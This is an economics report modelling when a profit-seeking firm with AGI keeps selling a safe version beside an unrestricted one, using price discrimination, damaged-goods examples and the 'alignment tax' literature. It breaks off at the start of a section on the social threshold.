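# Costly safety in AGI development: when a profit-seeking firm sells a safe version and when it does not

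## The question and the economics it needs

A firm that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, has to decide what to sell. It can sell only an unrestricted version, which does whatever the buyer asks, including harmful things, or it can also sell a safe version, which is the same product with limits or safeguards that prevent the harm. Selling both can be more profitable, even for a firm that cares only about money. But if each unit of the safe version costs extra to supply, the firm will drop that version once the extra cost is high enough. Society may still want the safe version at that point, because many of the people harmed by the unrestricted version never bought anything from the firm. This report is about the gap between the cost at which the firm stops selling the safe version and the cost at which stopping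 would be right for society.

### Where the question comes from

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) gave little explanation beyond saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The dismissal was more than a personnel matter because, on paper, people with no stake in the company's profits could overrule people who had one. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 so that it could raise capital, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge, and the independent directors held no shares.

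In practice, Altman's dismissal lasted five days. The Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos* (2023) reported that he would return and answer to a different board, with the firing "still largely unexplained". Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported the formal reinstatement on 29 November. Microsoft, OpenAI's commercial partner, gained a non-voting observer on the new board, as OpenAI told its staff.

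A few weeks later the economist Joshua Gans, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, set aside the boardroom quarrel and asked whether the arrangement could ever have worked. In his formal model, published in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), he makes assumptions that favour OpenAI's founders: the risks of AGI are real, a safe AGI product is possible, and some funders would give up profit to support one. He still concludes that a developer with such backers could not minimise the harm from the unrestricted products of for-profit firms.

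Gans also concedes that a safe version was possible "(and could be done cheaply)". This does not weaken the essay's pessimistic conclusion, since a plan that fails when safety is cheap is unlikely to succeed when it is expensive. But the essay's more optimistic claim does depend on safety being cheap. Gans argues that even a for-profit firm with no competitors has an incentive to release safe AGI, because doing so lets it charge more to the users who value the unrestricted product. That incentive is worth a limited amount per user, so a high enough cost of safety would eliminate it. The essay also does not specify whether "cheaply" means cheap to develop or cheap to supply to each customer, and the two lead to quite different conclusions.

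The following sections relax the assumption in a small model with two groups of users. The model is an illustration for this purpose only, and neither it nor its thresholds come from Gans.

### Costs, prices and harm to outsiders

A fixed cost is paid once, like a bakery's oven, and a unit cost is paid for each item, like the flour in a loaf. AI's costs are mostly fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) estimates that training a leading model often costs more than $100 million up front, while generating one more piece of text or code costs close to zero. This understates the unit cost, because every answer uses chips and electricity. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that a provider's running costs rise in proportion to the tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) that its customers use. Only the difference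 in cost between the two versions matters for the present question, so the model sets the unit cost of the unrestricted version to zero and writes *c*, the unit cost of safety, for the extra cost of providing the safe version to one user.

Safety can add a fixed cost or a cost for each user, and a growing user base lowers the cost per user only when the cost is fixed. A safeguard that costs $50 million to develop and nothing to run works out to $50 per user with a million users and 50 cents with a hundred million. A safeguard that costs $2 a year for each user stays at $2 however many users there are.

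Timing matters as well. Let *m* be the extra revenue that the firm earns by offering the safe version, per user who takes it, let *N* be the number of those users, and let *F* be the cost of development. Before development, the safe version pays if

$$N(m - c) > F.$$

Once the firm has spent *F*, it cannot recover that money, so the condition reduces to *m* > *c*. Similarly, a bakery that has already bought its oven keeps baking as long as a loaf brings in more than the flour costs, however expensive the oven was. Tsoy makes the same distinction for the fees that AI providers charge other businesses. A fee per token raises the cost of each unit those businesses sell, so they sell less, while a flat fee does not change their output.

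The monopoly price is the price that earns a sole seller the most. Suppose a publisher owns the only rights to a novel, printing costs nothing, and there are ten possible readers. Seven would pay up to $30 and three would pay up to $12; these maximums are their willingness to pay. The publisher would take $210 by selling seven copies at $30, or $120 by selling ten at $12. It therefore charges $30, and three readers go without the book even though supplying them would cost nothing.

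If the publisher could charge each group its own price, which is called price discrimination, it would take in $246. Publishers can't see how much each customer is willing to pay, so they bring out a hardback and then a paperback, and let readers sort themselves by which one they buy. Airlines do something similar with cabins.

Economists judge such an outcome by its total surplus, which is what the goods are worth to the people who get them minus what it costs to supply them. The price cancels out because each dollar a reader pays is a dollar the publisher receives. Total surplus in the example is $210 with one price and $246 with two. Despite its bad reputation, price discrimination helps here because three more people get the book.

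Now suppose the printing works pollutes a river and does $15 of damage per copy to people downstream. Harm to people outside the sale is an externality, and total surplus has to count it. The copies for the seven keen readers are still worth printing, but the three cheap copies each destroy $3 of value, even though both the reader and the publisher are content with the deal. If a cleaner process could prevent the damage for $1 more per copy, society would gain $14 on every copy made that way. The publisher would lose $1 per copy, so it will not switch unless it has some other reason to want clean copies.

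With AGI there may be such a reason, because a safe version can be both the clean copy and the paperback. It can prevent harm and also be the cheaper edition that lets the firm charge more for the full one. This is Gans's optimistic claim, which may fail if the safe version has an extra cost, *c*.

Others describe AI firms in much the same terms as the publisher on the river. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies count only the immediate benefits of deployment and leave the risk of misalignment to society, unless liability or some price on the risk stops them. Tsoy's model can also produce too little safety, but for a different reason. The businesses that use an AI system bear the cost of its accidents, yet the provider may still underinvest because it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them. But in this model firms buy safety in advance, in the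 form of training data, and the model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes and has no counterpart to *c*.

### The "alignment tax"

AI researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, groups developer time, computing power and lost performance together under the term.

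The idea began as a claim about delay. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning adds time*, proposed that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. One of his comparisons was with space probes, which need exceptional testing because nobody can correct them after launch. Wiktionary traces the later name, *alignment tax*, to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea and spoke of "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He was describing a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent.

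Machine-learning papers narrowed this to test scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used "alignment tax" for the drop in scores on some language tasks after they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human judgements of its answers. That sense is still common in technical work. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's general test score before safety training minus its score afterwards, and *SAVeR²* (2026) does the same for reasoning ability. Test scores are worth measuring, but a firm cannot learn from them what the safe version will cost to supply.

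Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, got closer to that in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which separates lost performance, the expense of development, and the time it takes to get a model ready for release. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already made a similar division, but it put the costs of building and operating a system under one heading, and here they need to be separated. Leike's development tax is a fixed cost. It pays for researchers, human labellers and computing, and he reckons that most of it would be about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

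Leike measures running costs through performance. If the aligned model does worse at some task, it gets more computing for each answer until it does as well as the unaligned one, and the percentage increase is the tax. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike also describes a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and he puts its tax at 40%. Counted the same way as the first example, the tax is 30%, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. If the computing for one user costs $20 a month, a 30% tax makes *c* $6.

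Filters that check requests and answers belong in *c* too, because the extra tokens add to the running cost, as *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found for several current defences. So would the wages of people who review risky requests. And *c* is an average over everything that a user does, so it can be modest even where the safeguard itself is very expensive. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* calculates that treatment costing 100 times the normal amount, applied to 0.1% of actions, adds roughly 10% to the total. (This takes the risky actions to be no bigger than the others. If they are the long and difficult jobs, the share goes up.)

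Lost performance that more computing cannot restore has a different effect. The firm pays nothing extra to supply the weaker product, but some buyers will pay less for it. The model represents this on the demand side, as a premium that some users would pay for the unrestricted version. It leaves out development spending, *F*, by assuming that the firm has already paid for both versions, and it leaves out delay because the firm already has its AGI. These assumptions limit where the model applies. For a company that has yet to develop a safe version, *F* could determine whether it does so before *c* became relevant, and a company in a race might worry more about lost months than about either.

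Some definitions of the safety tax sound like *c* but mean something else. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls it the "marginal cost" of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. In the paper's model, however, developers in a race divide their computing power between safety and performance, and nobody sells anything by the unit. *Safety tax functions*, another forum essay, distinguishes problems that one good solution settles from those that require ongoing spending, such as computer security. Ongoing spending is still not a unit cost if it stays the same when the number of users doubles.

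Christiano was talking about someone who insists on alignment for their own benefit, because an AI that does not try to do what its owner wants is a poor purchase. The buyer of unrestricted AGI may get what they want while harming someone else. According to LessWrong's entry, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if alignment does not reduce performance. But a firm whose *c* is zero still has a reason to sell unrestricted AGI, because some customers will pay extra for what the limits take away.

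## Why a firm would sell a safe version when safety costs nothing extra

Some customers would pay extra for unrestricted AGI, which gives the firm a reason to sell a safe version too. If it sells the safe version to everyone else at a lower price, it can charge those customers the full amount for the unrestricted one. A small model with one firm and two groups of users is enough to show this.

### The two groups

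Each user buys one subscription or none. Ordinary users have no use for the capabilities the limits remove, so they would pay up to *v* for either version. Capability-seeking users would pay up to *v* for the safe version and up to *v* + *d* for the unrestricted one, where the premium *d* is the value they place on avoiding the limits. They make up a share λ of all users, and ordinary users make up the remaining 1 − λ. In the numerical example, *v* is $100, *d* is $40 and λ is 0.2. These figures are invented and stay the same from here on unless stated otherwise.

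| | Share of users | Would pay for the safe version | Would pay for the unrestricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 − λ = 80% | *v* = $100 | *v* = $100 |
| Capability-seeking users | λ = 20% | *v* = $100 | *v* + *d* = $140 |

The unit cost of safety, *c*, is zero for now. The harm per use, *h*, is the damage to third parties when one user has the unrestricted version. The firm does not pay for this damage. The model uses the same *h* for every user, which is reasonable for accidents and stolen accounts, where the harm has little to do with what the customer wanted. This assumption is less reasonable for deliberate misuse, since the people planning it are probably among those who would pay the premium.

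### Two prices instead of one

Suppose first that the firm sells only the unrestricted version. At $100 everyone buys it, and the firm earns $100 per user. At any higher price the firm loses the ordinary users, so the most it can earn is $140 from each capability-seeking user, or 0.2 × $140 = $28 averaged over all users. The firm therefore charges $100. It would rather charge the capability-seeking users $140 and everyone else $100, but it can't tell them apart, and they would all buy at the lower price.

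The safe version solves this problem. The firm sells it at *v* and raises the price of the unrestricted version to *v* + *d*. An ordinary user chooses the safe version, which is worth $100 to them and costs $100, because the unrestricted version would leave them $40 worse off. A capability-seeking user breaks even on both, because each version costs what it is worth to them, $100 for the safe one and $140 for the unrestricted one.

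A small discount breaks the ties. If the firm charges $99 for the safe version and $138 for the unrestricted one, an ordinary user comes out $1 ahead with the safe version and $38 behind with the unrestricted one. A capability-seeking user comes out $1 ahead with the safe version and $2 ahead with the unrestricted one, and so buys the unrestricted one. Because a discount of a cent or two would work just as well, economists usually ignore it and assume that undecided buyers do what suits the seller.

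For any values of *v* and *d*, two limits apply. The price of the safe version, $p_S$, cannot exceed *v*, or ordinary users leave. The price of the unrestricted version, $p_U$, cannot exceed it by more than *d*, or capability-seeking users switch to the safe version:

$$p_S \le v, \qquad p_U - p_S \le d.$$

The firm raises both prices to the limit, and its profit per user is

$$(1-\lambda)v + \lambda(v+d) = v + \lambda d = 100 + 0.2 \times 40 = 108.$$

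| What the firm sells | Profit per user | Users with the unrestricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted version at $100 | $100 | 100% |
| Unrestricted version at $140 | $28 | 20% |
| Safe version at $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Safe version at $100, unrestricted version at $140 | $108 | 20% |

Adding the safe version therefore raises profit from $100 to $108 per user and cuts the share of users with unrestricted use from 100% to 20%. Average harm falls from *h* to 0.2*h* per user, but the firm would make the same choice whatever the size of *h*. It would not sell only the safe version, because that would earn $8 less per user than selling both, even though it would eliminate the harm.

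The extra $8 comes from the capability-seeking users, who value the unrestricted version at $140 but paid only $100 for it when everyone was charged the same price. Now the firm collects that $40 difference from a fifth of its users. A larger premium group would give the firm more reason to offer the safe version, but it would also mean more people using the unrestricted one. If λ were 0.5, the firm would earn $120 from selling two versions, and half of all users would have the unrestricted one. If nobody would pay a premium, the firm would earn $100 whichever version it sold and would have no financial reason to prefer either.

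Gans describes the same two kinds of customer, some who would pay more for an unrestricted product and others who "may not care". The essay also relies on the table's ranking, in which a developer that sells only safe AGI earns less than a for-profit firm that sells both safe and unrestricted versions, even if neither has a competitor. The for-profit firm therefore has more to gain from reaching AGI first. Gans concedes at the end that a socially minded effort could, at best, make safe products slightly easier to get, and that for-profit firms could then use them in this way.

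### The slow printer

In economics, a damaged good is a product that its maker has deliberately made worse in order to sell it alongside the full version. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996), the standard work, found that manufacturers who damage part of their output to price discriminate can leave everyone better off.

Their best-known example is a printer. In May 1990 IBM introduced the LaserPrinter E, which printed five pages a minute, compared with ten for the original LaserPrinter, and sold for about 60% of the price. McAfee (2001) quotes a test by PC Labs, which found that the two models' controllers differed only by five chips that made the printer pause, and that IBM had "gone to some expense" to add them. According to Tech Monitor, the E had a slower engine from another manufacturer, Okidata, but the same report says that owners could convert it to the ten-page model, which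 fits the PC Labs account better. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) explains that the cheaper model let IBM reach a new group of buyers, while its slowness deterred those willing to pay more.

A worse product can benefit everyone if it reaches people who would otherwise go without. In the publisher example, the single edition at $30 sold to seven keen readers and left out three who would pay only $12. Suppose the publisher adds a paperback, which is worth $12 to those three and $14 to the keen readers. If the paperback costs $12, a keen reader could gain $2 by buying it, so the hardback can cost no more than $28. The publisher takes in $232 instead of $210, the keen readers each save $2, and three more people have the book. If the paperback cost $11 and the hardback $27, those three would each gain $1 as well, and the publisher would still take in $222.

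If the keen readers also valued the paperback at only $12, the publisher could keep the hardback at $30 and take in $246, the same as if it knew what each reader would pay. *Damaged Durable Goods* (Hahn, 2002) makes this point for any reduced version that both groups value equally. The AGI model makes the same generous assumption about the safe version, and this lets the firm collect the whole premium. Hahn calls the general condition for a damaged good to be profitable "quite stringent", because the reduction must lower the product's value much more for high-paying buyers than for the others. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) proves that selling a damaged good is never profitable if both versions cost the same to make and the reduced one is worth the same fraction of the full value to everyone.

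Unlike the publisher, the AGI firm gains no new buyers when it adds the safe version, because at $100 everyone was already buying. Economists tend to be suspicious of extra versions that bring in no new buyers. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, imagine a newsletter that is worth $20 to each of 100 impatient readers and $6 to each of 1,000 patient ones. The best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600. The newsletter's publisher then delays the cheap edition from Wednesday to Friday, when it is worth $5 to either kind of reader. Selling 1,000 late copies at $5 and 100 prompt ones at $20 brings in $7,000. Profit rises by $400, but the delay destroys $1 of value for each of 1,000 readers. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, concludes more generally that an extra version probably helps if it serves people the seller would otherwise have left out, and does harm if it doesn't.

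The safe version fails that test, but it doesn't destroy any value either, because ordinary users lose nothing from the limits. The firm and its customers together get $108 per user both before and after the firm introduces the safe version, and only the division between them changes. The gain to society lies outside the sale, in the harm that 80% of users no longer cause. The IBM case has no such gain, because slowing a printer doesn't protect anybody.

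The result would be different with a larger λ. Suppose that 80% of users are capability-seeking. A firm with only the unrestricted version would charge $140 and leave the ordinary users out, because 0.8 × $140 is $112, more than the $100 it would earn by selling to everyone. Adding the safe version at $100 would bring the ordinary users in and raise profit to $132 without making any buyer worse off, as in the more favorable cases of damaged goods. But it would not reduce harm, because 80% of users would have the unrestricted version either way. The safe version reduces harm only if the firm would otherwise have sold the unrestricted one to everybody, which it does when λ is below *v*/(*v* + *d*), or about 0.71 with these numbers.

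The printer is a better comparison on cost. IBM paid for five extra chips in every slow printer, much as a firm would pay to run a filter on every request to a safe AGI, and Hahn notes that the slow model was clearly more expensive to produce than the fast one. Varian gives a similar example from Federal Express, which would typically make a second trip rather than deliver a standard package early with the morning's urgent ones. According to *When is price discrimination profitable*, Deneckere and McAfee showed that everyone can gain even if the reduced version costs more per unit. So a positive *c* does not by itself rule out the safe version.

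### Why the restriction has to be a safety restriction

IBM could have damaged its printer in other ways, and an AGI firm can also choose how to degrade its product. Varian advises sellers to design the product for the top of the market and then remove features for everyone else. The features to remove are those that high-paying customers would miss most and other customers would miss least, and these need not be the dangerous ones.

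Suppose capability-seeking users care about speed and ordinary users don't mind waiting. The firm can then sell a fast unrestricted version at $140 and a slow unrestricted version at $100. It earns the same $108 per user, but every user has unrestricted AGI. The hopeful result of the two-group model therefore holds only if safety limits separate the two groups at least as well as any other restriction the firm could impose. If slowness or a usage cap separates them better, the firm has a financial incentive to use that instead.

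Price discrimination can even give a firm a reason to make its product more dangerous. McAfee describes how DuPont and Rohm & Haas sold the plastic methyl methacrylate to industry as a powder for 85 cents a pound and to dental laboratories as a liquid for $22. At those prices, bootleggers could profit by extracting the dental material from the powder. One of Rohm & Haas's licensees suggested adding a trace of arsenic or lead to the powder so that the Food and Drug Administration would confiscate the bootleg supply. An internal document called this "a very fine method of controlling the bootleg situation". The company apparently never did it, but spread a rumour that it had.

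### Converting, sharing and competition

The bootleggers' trick would also work on AGI if customers could turn the safe version into the unrestricted one. The University of Groningen article describes a DVD player that Sharp sold in the United States in two models. Only the more expensive model played European discs, but the sole difference between them was a piece of plastic that hid a button on the cheaper model's remote control, which anyone could pry off with a knife.

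Suppose the time, trouble and risk of removing the safety limits are worth *k* dollars to a user. A capability-seeking user can buy the safe version and convert it, so the firm cannot charge more than *k* extra for the unrestricted one. If *k* is $15, the unrestricted version sells for $115 and profit falls from $108 to $103 per user. If *k* is close to zero, the firm has almost no reason to offer two versions, and anyone who buys the safe one can easily turn it into the unrestricted one.

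If a firm gives customers a copy of the model to run on their own machines, *k* is small for anyone with the skill to alter the model. *Structured access* (2022) recommends letting people use an AI system without giving them enough information to make a modified version, because safety features do much less good if users can get round them. The paper recommends this to prevent misuse, but a firm that wants to protect a $40 price difference has a commercial reason to do the same, so its interests here match those of third parties.

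Resale of the safe version doesn't hurt the firm, since anyone can already buy it for $100. Sharing the unrestricted version is a bigger problem. If one person buys a subscription for $140 and passes on requests from nine others, the firm loses nine sales, and all ten people have the unrestricted version. The model rules this out by assuming that each user needs their own subscription. A real firm could partly achieve the same effect by charging for use rather than for the account.

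The model also assumes a single seller, which is more than price discrimination requires. IBM had competitors, and the LaserPrinter E was priced in line with a new Hewlett-Packard model aimed at households. But the firm does need enough market power to keep charging its capability-seeking users $140, and Gans concludes that a for-profit firm facing competition would sell only the unrestricted product.

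The model also has only one period. Hahn mainly studies goods that last for years, whose buyers may wait for a lower price. A damaged version then has a second use, because the seller can use it to get less keen buyers to buy early and is then less tempted to cut the price later. Hahn shows that a seller who rents the product out faces the one-period problem, and a subscription to an AI service is a kind of rental.

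### If the firm can tell its customers apart

Selling two versions helps a firm cope with not knowing each buyer's tastes. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) assumes a seller who knows roughly how tastes vary across the market but cannot tell buyers apart before a sale or stop resale.

A seller who can tell which group each buyer belongs to does not have to let buyers choose between versions. In Varian's version of the problem, the seller gives each group the quality that creates the most value for that group and charges the group all of that value. Ordinary users value both versions of AGI equally, so the firm could sell the unrestricted version to them at $100 and to capability-seeking users at $140. It would earn $108 per user, the same as with two versions, but everyone would have unrestricted AGI. When *c* is zero, the firm is indifferent between the two arrangements,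 but any unit cost of safety, however small, would make it prefer to sell only the unrestricted version.

Firms can sometimes learn a lot about what a customer would pay. McAfee describes how the electricity company Niagara Mohawk worked out what it would cost each of its largest customers to generate their own power, then offered to supply them for slightly less. An AI provider that processes its customers' requests on its own computers may learn just as much about them. It would still have to stop customers who paid $100 from passing on their access to those it charges $140. Customers who knew that their requests affected the price might also start to hide what they wanted.

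The firm could also check its customers to find out who can safely have the unrestricted version. Suppose half the capability-seeking users fail this check and buy the safe version instead. Unrestricted use then falls to 10% of users, and profit falls to $104 per user. The firm still earns more than it would by selling one version at one price, but it earns $40 less from each customer it turns down, and nothing in the model so far gives it a reason to turn them down.

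## When a unit cost makes the firm drop the safe version

Suppose the unit cost of safety, *c*, is no longer zero. The firm pays this cost only for its ordinary users, since capability-seeking users buy the unrestricted version. The cost does not change what users are willing to pay, so the best prices for the two versions are still $100 and $140.

### The private threshold

The firm now keeps *v* − *c* from each ordinary user and *v* + *d* from each capability-seeking user. Averaged over all users, its profit from selling both versions is

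$$(1-\lambda)(v-c) + \lambda(v+d) = v + \lambda d - (1-\lambda)c.$$

If it sells only the unrestricted version, it can charge a low price or a high one. At the low price, *v*, everyone buys and it earns *v* per user. Selling both versions earns at least as much if the premiums, λ*d*, cover the cost of safety, (1 − λ)*c*. At the high price, *v* + *d*, only capability-seeking users buy. Selling both versions earns at least as much as that if *c* is no higher than *v*, because each ordinary user then pays at least what the safe version costs to supply. The firm keeps the safe version only if it passes both tests, so the private threshold is

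$$c_{\text{private}} = \min\left(v,\ \frac{\lambda d}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

In the numerical example, *v* is $100 and λ*d*/(1 − λ) is $8/0.8, so the threshold is $10. The number of users of each type gives the same figure. There are four ordinary users for every capability-seeking one, so the $40 premium from each capability-seeking user has to pay for four ordinary users' safety, which leaves $10 for each of them.

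| Unit cost of safety, *c* | Profit per user from both versions | Profit per user from the unrestricted version alone | Users with the unrestricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $108 | $100 | 20% |
| $5 | $104 | $100 | 20% |
| $10 | $100 | $100 | 20% or 100% (the firm is indifferent) |
| $20 | $92 | $100 | 100% |

When *c* is $20, the safe version sells for $100 and earns a margin of $80. The firm drops it anyway, because the same customer would pay $100 for the unrestricted version, which has no such cost. For every five users, dropping the safe version saves $20 on each of four and gives up a $40 premium on the fifth. So a firm can truthfully report that its safe product makes money and still have a financial reason to withdraw it.

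For a subscription that uses $20 of computing, the firm keeps the safe version if what Leike calls the alignment tax is 30%, is indifferent at 50%, and drops the safe version at 100%. A model that always writes two answers has a tax of 100%.

### What happens at the threshold

Below the threshold, a rise in *c* reduces the firm's profit but doesn't change its prices or the share of customers with the unrestricted version, which stays at 20%. Just above the threshold, the firm withdraws the safe version and cuts the price of the unrestricted one from $140 to $100, and the share rises to 100%.

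The firm's profit barely changes at that point. If *c* rises from $9.90 to $10.10, the profit from selling both versions falls from $100.08 to $99.92 per user. That 16-cent difference is enough to make the firm drop the safe version, and another 80% of users then get unrestricted AGI.

No customer has a reason to complain either. Ordinary users still pay $100 for something worth $100 to them, and capability-seeking users save $40 each. Average harm rises from 0.2*h* to *h* per user, but people who have no dealings with the firm bear it. This would change if ordinary users were willing to pay for safety itself, which the model does not yet include.

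The jump is abrupt because the model has only two groups. In *Pricing Damaged Goods*, McAfee studies buyers whose valuations vary continuously, and finds that production cost can determine whether a seller offers the reduced version but not how many people buy the full one. That result depends on both versions costing the same. If only the safe version has the extra cost, the firm saves *c* whenever a customer switches to the unrestricted version. With a continuous range of premiums, the firm would narrow the gap between its two prices as *c* rose to get more customers to switch, so unrestricted use would start to rise while the safe version was still on sale.

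### When the firm would rather lose its ordinary users

The threshold can also equal *v*, the most that an ordinary user would pay. Suppose *v* is still $100, but half of all users are now capability-seeking and the premium is $150. There is then one premium for each ordinary user, which could cover up to $150 of safety per ordinary user, but the firm drops the safe version once that safety costs more than $100.

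This is because the firm's best alternative has changed. If it sells only the unrestricted version, it can charge $100 and earn $100 per user, or charge $250, sell only to capability-seeking users, and earn $125 per user, averaged over all users. It would therefore charge $250 and lose the ordinary users.

| Unit cost of safety, *c* | Profit per user from both versions | Profit per user from the unrestricted version alone, at $250 | Users with the unrestricted version | Users with the safe version |
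|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $175 | $125 | 50% | 50% |
| $50 | $150 | $125 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | $125 | $125 | 50% | 50% or none |
| $120 | $115 | $125 | 50% | none |

The firm collects the $150 premium whether or not it sells the safe version, so the premium gives it no reason to pay for safety. Each ordinary user's subscription has to cover its own cost, *c*. Once *c* passes $100, it no longer does, and the firm stops serving these users. Unrestricted use stays at 50%, and the other half of users have no AGI.

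The threshold equals *v* whenever λ is at least *v*/(*v* + *d*), which is 0.4 with these numbers and about 0.71 with the original ones. The same cut-off determined whether adding the safe version reduced unrestricted use when safety cost nothing extra. For a given *v*, then, the firm drops the safe version at a lower cost in markets where that version keeps people away from unrestricted use than in markets where it does nothing to reduce harm.

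Assuming that the unrestricted version has no unit cost doesn't affect the $10 threshold, because the firm would pay the ordinary running cost for every user whichever version it sold. The assumption does matter when the firm's alternative is not to serve ordinary users at all. If each version cost $20 per user to run before any spending on safety, the firm in the $250 example would stop serving ordinary users once *c* passed $80.

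### What moves the threshold

In the original example, the threshold depends on the premium *d* and the share λ of users who would pay it. Doubling *d* from $40 to $80 doubles the threshold from $10 to $20. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles it, from $4.44 to $10, because more users pay the premium and their premiums have to cover the cost of safety for fewer others.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose *c* is $8. If 20% of users are capability-seeking, the firm sells both versions, and 20% of users have the unrestricted one. If only 10% are capability-seeking, selling both would earn $96.80 per user, so the firm sells only the unrestricted version and everyone has it. The market with less appetite for unrestricted AGI ends up with five times as much unrestricted use. For the firm to keep the safe version, λ must be at least

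$$\frac{c}{c+d},$$

which is one in six when *c* is $8. However tastes are divided between the two groups, a profit-seeking firm with that cost and that premium will never bring unrestricted use below one in six of its customers.

The value of AGI to ordinary users, *v*, does not affect the $10 threshold. If both groups valued AGI at $900 more and the premium stayed at $40, the safe version would sell for $1,000, and the firm would still drop it once safety cost more than $10, or 1% of the price. The firm could easily afford that cost, but it would earn more by dropping the safe version. A more valuable AGI raises the threshold only if the premium grows too. That could well happen, since the people who want the dangerous capabilities may value them more as the system improves.

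The harm per use, *h*, appears nowhere in the formula. The threshold is $10 whether each unrestricted user does $1 of damage to third parties or $1 million. The choice looks different in Tsoy's model, where the businesses that use an AI system pay for its accidents. The unit cost of each business is then

$$a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}},$$

where *n* is the effective amount of data used for safety training, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much imperfect training adds to that, and β how quickly more data helps. More safety therefore lowers the unit cost. In the two-group model the damage falls on outsiders, so the firm sees what safety costs and none of what it prevents.

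The threshold also depends on how much of the premium the firm can collect. If converting the safe version cost capability-seeking users only $15, the threshold would fall to $3.75. It would also fall if the firm had another way to separate the two groups. Suppose the firm could sell a slow unrestricted version to ordinary users for $100 and a fast one to capability-seeking users for $120. It would earn $104 per user with no spending on safety, so selling the safe version would have to yield a profit above $104 per user instead of $100, which would happen only if *c* were below $5.

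Ten dollars is therefore a generous estimate for a market with these premiums. The estimate also depends on both groups valuing the safe version equally, which makes that version the kind of reduced product McAfee considers ideal for a seller. If capability-seeking users valued it more than ordinary users do, the firm would have less money left to pay for safety.

### Fixed costs and the size of the market

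So far the firm has already paid to develop both versions. Suppose instead that it still has to spend *F* to develop the safe one, and let *N* now be the total number of users. Developing the safe version and selling it beside the unrestricted one pays if

$$N\bigl(\lambda d - (1-\lambda)c\bigr) > F.$$

This applies where the firm would otherwise sell the unrestricted version to everyone, as in the original example. The expression in brackets is the gain per user from selling both versions. If it is positive, a large enough market will cover any development cost, but if it is negative, more customers make the loss bigger. The table shows the $50 million safeguard from earlier at various running costs.

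| Unit cost of safety, *c* | Gain per user from selling both versions | Users needed to recover $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8.00 | 6.25 million |
| $5 | $4.00 | 12.5 million |
| $9 | $0.80 | 62.5 million |
| $10 | $0 | no number is enough |
| $12 | −$1.60 | no number is enough |

At a unit cost of $12, a firm with 100 million users would lose $160 million by continuing to sell the safe version, on top of the $50 million it had spent on development. It would do better to withdraw the safe version and write off the $50 million. This could easily happen if the firm developed the safe version expecting a unit cost of $5 and the cost turned out to be $12. Even heavy past spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that a firm will keep selling what it developed.

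Research on AI competition often treats safety as something developers pay for in advance. In Tsoy's model, profit from sales is proportional to market size, so the same safety data is worth more to a business with more customers but costs no more to collect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how competing developers divide their efforts between speed and safety. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on which side of a cut-off the firms are on. The private threshold, by contrast, does not depend on the firm's resources, so a rich profit-maximizing firm will drop the safe version at the same unit cost as a poor one.

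The threshold also affects which safety research is worth paying for. Suppose the firm has 10 million users and *c* is $20, so it sells only the unrestricted version. Research that cut *c* to $12 would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would earn the firm nothing because the safe version would still not be worth selling. Cutting *c* to $5 would earn the firm $40 million, and making safety free would earn it $80 million, the most it could gain from such research. A firm that expects its research to leave *c* above the threshold has no commercial reason to start, even if others could later bring *c* below it.

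Gans is modestly hopeful about socially minded efforts to make safe products easier to supply, but the same arithmetic limits what they can achieve. Their effect depends on which cost they reduce and how high that cost is to begin with. Publishing the design of a good filter could save every firm the expense of developing one, but each firm would still have to pay to run it on every request. Cutting that running cost from $12 to $9 would reduce unrestricted use from 100% to 20%, while cutting it from $30 to $12 would leave unrestricted use at 100%.

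A developer with different aims would keep selling the safe version after *c* passed $10. Gans's idealised version of OpenAI tries to minimise the amount of unrestricted AGI in use, on condition that it breaks even. If it were the only seller in the two-group model, it could sell the safe version alone to everyone at $100. With *c* at $20, it would earn $80 per user towards its development costs, and it could continue at any *c* below $100 as long as the remaining revenue covered those costs. Gans doubts that such a developer would reach AGI first or have the market to itself. But a profit-seeking monopolist with the same customers and technology would withdraw the safe version at the $10 threshold, when each subscription still brought in $90, so the threshold has little to do with what a seller can afford.

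## When safety is worth its cost to society but not to the firm

The firm drops the safe version once the unit cost of safety exceeds $10, however much harm the unrestricted version does. Whether this is bad for society depends on *h*, the harm per use of the unrestricted version. From here on, welfare means total surplus minus the harm to third parties.

### The social threshold

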